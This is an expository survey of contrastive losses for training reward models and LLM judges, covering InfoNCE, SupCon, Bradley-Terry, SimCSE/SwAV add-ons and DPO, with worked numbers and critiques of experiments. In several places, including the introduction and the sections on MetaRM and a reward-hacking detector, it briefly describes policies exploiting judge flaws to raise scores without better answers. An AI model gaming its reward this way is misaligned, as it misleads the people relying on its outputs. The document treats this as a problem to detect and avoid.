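# Contrastive Learning for Judging and Ranking Language Model Outputs, With and Without Human Labels

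## Preference pairs, contrastive losses and the source of the labels

Contrastive learning methods train a neural network to score a positive example higher than one or more negative examples. Researchers have used these methods to learn representations of speech, images and text. Developers of large language models also use them to train judges, which are models that score a response to a prompt or pick the better of two responses.

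Some judges, called reward models, output a number. In the usual design, a language model reads the prompt and the response, and one extra linear layer turns its internal representation at the end of the text into a single score (*Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang et al., 2025). Other judges are ordinary language models that receive two answers in a prompt, with instructions on how to compare them, and write a verdict, often after some reasoning. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge.

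Developers want judges mainly because people cannot read and grade everything a model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, a reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A judge can also rank finished answers. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n candidates and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Judges also replace human raters in evaluation. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that many popular leaderboards use one fixed model, such as GPT-4, as the judge. A judge's mistakes probably do the most harm in training, because the policy can learn to exploit them and raise its score without writing better answers, a problem called reward hacking.

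### What a preference pair records

Judges are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Huo and colleagues give an example with the prompt "What is the function of mitochondria in a cell?" Response A calls mitochondria the powerhouses of the cell, which generate energy through cellular respiration. Response B is longer and more technical, and describes them as organelles that make proteins from messenger RNA. People prefer A, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B also scores it higher, giving 1.23 to A and −0.92 to B.

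The example also shows that a pair records which answer was preferred but not why. Response A is both more accurate and shorter, and as Huo and colleagues note, the two scores do not show whether the reward model has learned to reward correctness, brevity or both.

Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a preference pair need not be correct. It only has to be preferred to the other answer, and both may be wrong. Raters often also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only the direction. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of preference in the loss as a required margin between the two answers' scores, but the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains.

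Despite these losses of information, developers collect comparisons instead of grades because a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Comparing responses is also easier than writing them. Lambert considers this one of the main reasons that preference data works, since a person or a model can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce it.

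### Two contrastive losses

Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed from a comparison between examples, rather than from each example independently. By that definition, training a model to label single answers as correct or incorrect does not use a contrastive loss, even if the model is later used as a judge.

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. It starts from a context $c$, one positive example $x^{+}$ that belongs with it, and $K$ negatives $x^{-}_{1}, \dots, x^{-}_{K}$ that do not. A function $s$ measures how well an example fits the context. The loss is

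$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(c, x^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s(c, x^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(s(c, x^{-}_{k})/\tau\right)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in $s$ affect the loss. Some versions leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive when choosing one of the $K+1$ examples. Training lowers the loss by raising the context's similarity to its positive and lowering its similarity to the negatives.

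In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues applied this loss to recorded speech. The context was a summary of the recording so far, the positive was what came a fraction of a second later, and the negatives were other stretches of audio. This training used no labels, but a simple classifier on the resulting features told 251 speakers apart with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on speaker labels from the start.

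Accuracy depended on the choice of negatives. The same features identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, and with 57.3% when the researchers excluded the current recording from that mixture. Excluding it may have let the network reject many negatives by voice alone, so it had less need to learn about the sounds. Zhao similarly argues that if the rejected response in every preference pair is obviously bad, a reward model may learn to judge coarse qualities such as format and miss subtle ones such as truthfulness.

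InfoNCE allows one positive per context. Where class labels exist, many examples may belong together, and Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the loss to cover this case. Their supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, takes each example $i$ in a batch in turn as the anchor, the example with which it compares the rest. Let $A(i)$ be all the other examples in the batch, $P(i)$ those among them that share the anchor's label, and $z_i$ the normalised vector that the network produces for example $i$. The loss for one anchor is

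$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon},\,i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Each term is an InfoNCE loss with a different example from the same class as the positive, and the full loss averages these terms. It therefore pulls all members of a class together and pushes members of other classes away. Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging inside the logarithm, which seems equally natural, but accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet was only 67.4%, compared with 78.7% when averaging outside it.

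SupCon is limited for judging because its loss separates classes without ranking them. The set $P(i)$ depends only on which examples share a label, so swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a set of answers would not change the loss. A network trained on those answers will learn to gather them into two clusters, but the loss does not specify which cluster is better. Khosla and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the finished features to attach names to the classes, and a judge built this way would need a similar step.

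### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models need a loss with a direction, and nearly all of them get it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs. The model gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

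$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If one item has three times the strength of another, it wins three comparisons out of four.

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number. The standard remedy is to write $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ is unrestricted. Let $r_c$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response and $r_r$ its score for the rejected response to the same prompt. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_c}$ gives

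$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making the negative logarithm of their probability small. So the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

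This loss is InfoNCE with a single negative. The prompt is the context, the chosen response is the positive, the rejected response is the only negative, the reward score replaces the similarity $s$, and the temperature is 1. The InfoNCE fraction is then $e^{r_c}/(e^{r_c}+e^{r_r})$, which equals the sigmoid $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$. *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2024) notes the same identity for a pairwise loss that trains recommender systems. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same sigmoid form.

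*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) interprets the InfoNCE fraction as a probability. If every candidate's score receives a random disturbance from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and the candidate with the highest total wins, the fraction is exactly the probability that the positive wins. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. The paper criticises the Gumbel assumption for the usual kind of InfoNCE, where the similarity is a cosine and cannot exceed 1, because the Gumbel distribution has no upper limit and fits the most similar negatives badly. Reward scores have no upper limit either, so this criticism seems not to carry over to reward models.

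Some numbers make the losses easier to read. Suppose that the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. Now suppose that there are four rejected responses, each with a score of 0.4. The chosen response has to beat all of them at once, and InfoNCE gives

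$$-\log \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + 4e^{0.4}} = \log\left(1 + 4e^{-0.8}\right) \approx 1.03.$$

The loss is higher, although no score has changed, because the task is harder. A blind guess has a loss of 1.61 among five candidates and 0.69 between two. Loss values computed with different numbers of negatives are therefore not comparable.

A developer could instead split the five responses into four pairs, each with a loss of 0.37. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert reports that scattering these pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, because pairs from one prompt resemble each other, and that OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their losses. The early open models of the Starling series used a loss over the whole ranking,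 which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

The gap also determines how strongly each pair affects training. At a gap of 0.8, the loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a gradient of size $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. At the gap of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers, the size is about 0.10. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose scores are close or in the wrong order.

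The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. More generally, Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A high score from a reward model therefore does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms, and scores for answers to different prompts need not be comparable.

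### Where the labels come from

The labels alone determine which response the Bradley-Terry loss favors. If the labels in the worked example are swapped, so that the response with a score of 0.4 becomes the chosen one, the loss rises from 0.37 to 1.17, and training then raises that response's score relative to the other's. Reversing every pair in a dataset and flipping the sign of every score leaves each gap $r_c - r_r$ unchanged, and therefore the loss as well. A reward model can fit consistently reversed labels as closely and as confidently as correct ones, so low training loss is not evidence that a judge prefers the better answer.

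In the speech experiment, the positive example was the continuation that actually came next. There is no equally simple way to tell which of two answers is better. Methods for judging answers get their labels from four sources: human votes, pairs built so that one answer is worse, the model's own scores, and consistency among the model's answers.

Preference labels originally came from human votes. Collecting them can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars per project, according to Lambert, and the votes become outdated because they compare responses from older, weaker models. They are also noisy because raters get tired, read instructions differently and disagree about what matters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than preference data from models. This matters for training because noise partly cancels out over a large dataset,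 but bias does not.

A developer can avoid voting by building each pair so that the better response is known in advance. In Lambert's example, a request asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem from the full request and another from the request without the letter rule. The developer then attaches the full request to both, and the poem written without the rule becomes the rejected response. In mathematics, if an answer key exists, a correct solution can be the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response. Wang and colleagues use a variant for open-ended requests, in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question.

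These labels cost little to produce and are mostly right, but their accuracy depends on the construction working as intended. Lambert remarks that in the goldfish pair, the poem written without the rule was also the weaker poem, so a judge could learn to pick the winner without checking the first letters.

The model can also supply the labels itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have a model write four responses to a prompt and then grade each out of five. The highest-graded response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-graded the rejected one. This works for any prompt, including those for which nobody could build a reliably worse answer. The risk is that training reinforces the model's own grading errors. If the model overrates long answers, its pairs will favour them, and the next round of training will push it towards writing longer answers. Lambert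 cites some evidence for this concern, from studies in which language models graded inconsistently and favoured their own responses over those of other models.

Consistency among the model's answers is the least direct of the four. A judge that prefers A to B should still prefer A when their order is swapped, and a model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. Training can reward this kind of consistency without anyone labeling which verdict is right. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to judges within one model. The reversal problem is clearest here, because flipping every verdict of a perfectly consistent judge leaves the verdicts just as consistent. Training therefore needs some other information to determine which set of verdicts is right.

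### What "without human labels" leaves in place

Researchers in this area tend to use "label-free" to mean only that the training they describe uses no human preference labels. People are usually still involved in several ways.

People write most of the prompts. Wang and colleagues use no human preference labels in their training loop, but they draw 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of instructions that people wrote. People also decide what the judge should look for. Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt awards one point for relevance and further points for coverage, usefulness and other qualities, up to a total of five. Whoever wrote those criteria was deciding what makes a good answer, even though no person applied them to any particular response.

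The starting model is the most important remaining input and the hardest to account for. Wang and colleagues begin with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model whose developers had already used reward models trained on preference data. Such a model may have learned a good deal about what people like before the label-free training starts. If it then becomes a better judge, the improvement shows that this step needed no new human labels, but not that a judge could have reached the same level without any human labels at all.

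Yuan and colleagues start from an earlier stage of training, with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had only learned to predict text, but human preferences still enter through the data they add. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples, selected because people had ranked them highest, and on 1,630 examples of grading, kept only where the grades agreed with human rankings. New prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations. The later rounds of training add no new human judgments, but the model that grades outputs in those rounds learned to grade from examples filtered by human rankings.

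## Adding a contrastive loss to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the two answers and doesn't directly constrain the internal representations behind them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried adding a second loss that acts on those representations. They plotted the vectors that their reward model's last linear layer turns into scores, and found that the vectors for chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. They took this as a sign that the model was missing subtle differences, and hoped that contrastive learning would separate the two groups.

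They built their reward model on Llama 2 7B, a small model even then, and trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In many of these comparisons, the two answers are hard to tell apart. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same dataset, and all of them scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple signals, such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84, so the models had missed at least some differences that were not very subtle.

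### SimCSE and SwAV

The Fudan team borrowed two existing methods. The first, SimCSE, comes from Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, who wanted vectors that capture the meaning of sentences. Contrastive learning usually needs two versions of each example, and it is hard to alter a sentence without altering its meaning. Gao and colleagues left the sentence alone and passed it through the network twice with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off a fraction of the network's internal values. Each pass switches off different values, so input $i$ yields two slightly different vectors, $h_i$ and $h'_i$. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the loss for input $i$ is

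$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_i, h'_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\cos(h_i, h'_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

This loss is InfoNCE, where each input's positive is its second copy and its negatives are the second copies of all the other inputs.

The method depends on the two copies being different. Gao and colleagues measured a correlation of 82.5 (out of 100) with human ratings of sentence similarity at the usual dropout rate of 10%. The correlation fell to 71.1 without dropout, and to 43.6 when the same values were switched off in both passes. The Fudan team used a rate of 5%, which had given a correlation of 81.1 in Gao and colleagues' tests.

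The second method, SwAV, comes from work on images by Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*. It compares each vector with a set of $K$ learned reference vectors, called prototypes, instead of with other examples. Two versions of one image give vectors $h$ and $h'$. The method assigns each of them to the prototypes, as a list of shares $q$ or $q'$ that add up to 1. It then trains the network to predict each version's assignment from the other version's vector:

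$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q'_k \log p_k - \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p'_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share that the network predicts for prototype $k$ from $h$, and $p'_k$ the share that it predicts from $h'$. The network could make this trivially easy by sending every image to the same prototype. Caron and colleagues rule that out by requiring each batch to spread evenly over the prototypes.

To use either method on preference data, the Fudan team had to decide what counts as an example. Write $f_c$ and $f_r$ for the features of the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt. One option was to use the answers themselves, so that each pair contributes $f_c$ and $f_r$. The other was to use the differences, so that each pair contributes $f_c - f_r$ and $f_r - f_c$. The reasoning behind the second option was that the Bradley-Terry loss depends on differences, so the contrastive loss might as well work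 on them directly. Two methods and two kinds of example gave four variants, all trained with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

The weight $\beta$ was 1 for SimCSE and 0.1 or 0.5 for SwAV. The team computed the Bradley-Terry loss on both the originals and the dropout copies.

### Swapping chosen and rejected

The definitions show that the contrastive term cannot learn from the labels which answer in a pair was preferred. Swapping a pair's labels, so that the chosen answer becomes the rejected one, turns the first kind of example set from $\{f_c, f_r\}$ into $\{f_r, f_c\}$ and the second from $\{f_c - f_r,\ f_r - f_c\}$ into $\{f_r - f_c,\ f_c - f_r\}$. Both sets keep the same members. SimCSE and SwAV treat every member of the batch alike, so for a given network and given dropout choices, the contrastive loss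 and its gradient do not change.

The Fudan contrastive term therefore uses no preference labels. It stays the same whichever pairs are relabeled, even a random half of them. It uses even less information than SupCon, the supervised contrastive loss. SupCon stays the same if the two class names are exchanged throughout the data, but it changes if a single pair is relabeled, because that pair's two answers then switch classes.

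Only the Bradley-Terry term determines which answer the reward model learns to prefer, and the contrastive term does not test whether that preference is correct. Reversing every label and the sign of every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. If the score is $w \cdot f$, where $w$ is the last layer's weights and $f$ is the features, flipping the sign of $w$ reverses every score without changing the features, so the contrastive loss also stays the same. A contrastive term of this kind would therefore help a reward model learn reversed preferences just as much as correct ones.

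Another experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues shows how much the labels matter. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the score gaps for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, so the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the human label. New reward models trained only on the most negative tenth of the data, or only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Flipping the labels in those two subsets made the same answers useful training data, but it would not have changed the value of a contrastive term.

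When the examples are answers, SimCSE pushes the features of each answer away from those of every other answer in the batch, so it separates a chosen answer from other chosen answers as much as from rejected ones. Any grouping of the chosen answers on one side of the feature space therefore comes from the Bradley-Terry term.

With differences as examples, the effect is odder. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and let $u$ be the cosine between $d_i$ and the difference $d_j$ for another pair. The batch contains both $d_j$ and $-d_j$, so, leaving dropout noise aside, their joint contribution to the denominator is

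$$e^{u/\tau} + e^{-u/\tau} = 2\cosh(u/\tau).$$

This is smallest at $u = 0$, so the loss pushes the differences for separate prompts towards right angles. A judge that generalises needs those differences to share a component along $w$. Both are possible in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two loss terms still work against each other. This may be one reason why the variant using the answers themselves did best.

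### What the experiment found

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that the features of chosen and rejected answers overlapped less with SimCSE. When they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, rewards were steadier during training with the contrastive reward models than with the ordinary one. GPT-4 also slightly preferred the resulting policies' answers, and applying SimCSE to the answers themselves worked best overall.

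This evidence is thin. The overlap result comes from t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and does not reliably preserve distances. A steady reward helps training, but a consistently biased reward model can also produce one. GPT-4 judged answers to only 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With 100 prompts, the measured win rate between two equally good policies can easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction, so a slight preference may be due to chance. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 91% of the time and with one another 93% of the time, so using GPT-4 as the judge is less of a concern than the number of prompts. The researchers called their own evaluation incomplete and "less rigorous".

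The reward models also differed in more than the contrastive term. The contrastive models were trained with batches of 16 and the others with batches of 32, all for one pass through the data, so the contrastive models received about twice as many updates at the same learning rate. Their Bradley-Terry loss also included the dropout copies, which could have made them more robust even without a contrastive term. Training with the same batches and copies but with $\beta$ set to 0 would isolate the effect of the contrastive term.

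The small batches may have hurt SwAV in particular. A batch of 16 pairs contains 32 answers, too few to spread evenly over the 50 prototypes in the variant that used answers. Caron and colleagues dealt with this problem by storing about 3,000 vectors from earlier batches.

### Other losses that separate without ranking

The same Fudan report describes a second method, MetaRM, with a similar division of labour. As a policy trains, its answers drift away from those in the preference data, and the reward model starts to give them nearly equal scores. MetaRM samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and measures the absolute gaps between their scores. It makes a trial update to the reward model that widens those gaps, computes the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on the old human-labeled pairs at that point, and applies this gradient to the original parameters. Because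 the gaps are absolute, information about which answer is better comes only from the human-labeled pairs.

MetaRM has stronger support than the contrastive term. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 judged that the policy trained with MetaRM beat one trained with an ordinary reward model 54% of the time and lost 15%, and human raters gave similar figures. But repeating the procedure eventually stopped helping. The policy's win rate on these prompts against the model from before reinforcement learning rose from 44% to 69% over three rounds, then fell to 64% in the fourth, while the reward kept rising. At that point, wider gaps between scores apparently stopped reflecting better judgments.

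*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale. It first trains a reward model, without human labels, to tell whether answers come from the same policy or from different ones. The paper calls this ability "criterion-agnostic", because knowing that two answers come from different policies does not show which is better. A second stage trains the model on human rankings with a Bradley-Terry loss, and only this stage teaches it which answers people prefer.

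### Whether overlapping features matter

A linear layer can rank two answers correctly even if their features are almost identical, as long as they differ a little in the direction of $w$, so overlapping features may not be the defect that the Fudan team assumed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) measured how far neuron activations in small reward models differ between chosen and rejected answers, and found typical differences of only 0.002 to 0.008. The paper concludes that mostly the same neurons process both. That seems natural for two answers to the same question, and we can infer little from it about how well the model ranks them.

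There is a better argument that overlap does harm, and it concerns training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Its size is

$$\left(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\right)\,\lVert f_c - f_r \rVert .$$

The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The second is the distance between the two answers' features, which is unrelated to the error. If a model ranks two pairs the wrong way round, each by a margin of 0.8, the first factor is 0.69 for both. But if the features are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the first pair's update is ten times as large (6.9 versus 0.69). For the rest of the network, the distance sets an upper bound on the update, and measured gradients grew with distance among pairs with equal error.

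Pairs with similar features receive weak updates, and these are often the pairs that matter most. For example, a correct program and the same program with one logical error have similar features, while a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones. On the benchmark RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest feature distances and received the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by its feature distance, relative to a running average. In tests with two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, this improved the reward models throughout, with gains of more than 5% on reasoning.

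This suggests that the Fudan term could have helped, despite using no labels, by pushing the features of a pair apart and so strengthening the Bradley-Terry updates for pairs that had been too close. If so, reweighting the pairs addresses the problem more directly and needs no dropout copies or negatives. Swapping $f_c$ and $f_r$ also leaves the weight unchanged, because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

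Margins are another option, though researchers disagree about which pairs should have large ones. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires a larger score gap when two answers are similar and the model barely separates them, so that training concentrates on hard cases. The Fudan report does the opposite, using larger margins for pairs whose answers are clearly different. Both report improvements. One possible explanation is label noise. In HH-RLHF, many close pairs seem to be mislabeled, and a large margin would make the model learn those errors more firmly.

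More recent measurements suggest that language models group answers by quality to some extent without any contrastive term. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's internal states were more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. They feed these states to the reward model and keep updating its last layers as the policy trains. The preference labels for these updates come from the reward model itself, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt treated as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

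Grouping by overall preference can also hide weaknesses on particular qualities. Huo and colleagues froze existing reward models and trained simple classifiers to predict six qualities from the models' features. In the harder test, which had three grades per quality, the classifier for one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was right 87.3% of the time on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness. Pushing such a model's features further apart would not necessarily make it better at recognising correct answers.

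### A contrastive term that uses the preference label

The best evidence for adding a contrastive term to a reward model comes from a design that uses the labels. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn which intermediate states tend to lead to a goal. They treat each token of an answer as a state. For the positive example, they raise the similarity between the features of an earlier and a later token in the chosen answer. For the negative example, they lower the similarity between the features of a token from the chosen answer and one from the rejected answer. They add this contrastive term to the Bradley-Terry loss.

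Swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes this term, because the positive examples would then come from the other answer. Similarity alone still doesn't indicate which answer is better, but the labels make it possible to add that information afterwards. Nath and colleagues average the final features of all the chosen answers in the training data and treat the result as the goal. They consider a partial answer more promising the closer it is to this average.

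They tested the method mainly on mathematics, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, so the labels came from known results rather than human votes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Adding the contrastive loss to the Bradley-Terry loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. On HH-RLHF, it raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.2% to 70.5%.

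The gains shrank when the researchers used the reward model to train a policy. Over four runs, the policy's accuracy on mathematics was on average 1.7% higher than with the ordinary reward model. Similarity to the goal was more useful as a filter. A majority vote over 50 sampled solutions per problem on the MATH benchmark was right 55.6% of the time, which rose to 59.6% after the researchers discarded the roughly two thirds of solutions with negative similarity.

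As a side effect, an unfinished answer can score highly if it seems likely to end well, because the score and the similarity come from the same features. This helps a system abandon bad solutions early, but a model meant to judge finished essays should not reward incomplete ones.

### The supervised contrastive loss in judges

Hardly any published work trains a judge with SupCon itself. The nearest case is a detector of reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on a reward model's features to tell genuinely good answers from answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. Its loss adds SupCon, with "genuine" and "exploit" as the classes, to ordinary cross-entropy. The cross-entropy term is needed because SupCon separates the classes but doesn't train the classifier to output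 the right one.

The method may not work for preference pairs, because "chosen" and "rejected" describe an answer only relative to one alternative, while "genuine" and "exploit" describe it on its own. The chosen answer to a hard question may be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one, yet SupCon would still pull all the chosen answers together. The method seems better suited to data with absolute labels, such as correct and incorrect solutions.

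A loss can compare answers across a whole batch and still specify which should score higher. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains judges for images and text, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every chosen answer against every rejected answer in the batch, including answers to other prompts. This method faces the same difficulty as SupCon, but the paper reduces it by making each rejected answer a damaged copy of a good one, so that the two differ in little except the damage. The paper also tested the more common kind of pair, with human-written captions as the chosen answers and model-written captions as the rejected ones. The resulting judge was right on only 36% of a benchmark's comparisons, worse than guessing, and it favored captions that described things not in the image. The paper attributes this to the judge having learned differences in authorship, length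 and style along with differences in accuracy.

A fair test of SupCon would change only the loss. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau et al., 2025) makes this kind of comparison for reward models that score a simulated robot's progress, using the same base model, data and tasks for every method. A simple triplet loss, which only requires an example to be closer to a positive than to a negative, beat more elaborate recent objectives. Much of the improvement reported for those objectives may therefore have come from better data and architectures.

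For judges of text, the comparison would need at least five versions of one reward model, with equal numbers of updates and several random seeds:

- Bradley-Terry alone, with dropout copies
- Bradley-Terry with pairs reweighted by feature distance
- Bradley-Terry plus SimCSE
- Bradley-Terry plus SupCon
- Bradley-Terry plus SupCon, with the class labels shuffled at random within each pair for the SupCon term only

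If the last two did equally well, SupCon's benefit would come from spreading the features out, not from the labels. The test set should include close pairs with known right answers, such as correct programs and copies with a single error, because a contrastive term is supposed to help with such pairs.

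## Direct Preference Optimization as a contrastive loss

RLHF trains a reward model in order to improve a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using a loss of the same Bradley-Terry form. The trained policy can then also serve as a judge.

### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

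The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already uses. The policy $\pi_\theta$ should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, without moving far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it was before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

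The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

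This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this distribution:

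$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.07 makes an answer about twice as likely under $\pi^*$ as another answer with the same probability under the reference model.

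Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

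Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are $+2$ for the chosen answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

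The gradient shows what an update does. Write $\hat r$ for $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right].$$

Each step is meant to raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$ is 0.38 in the example, down from 0.5 at the start, and it approaches zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

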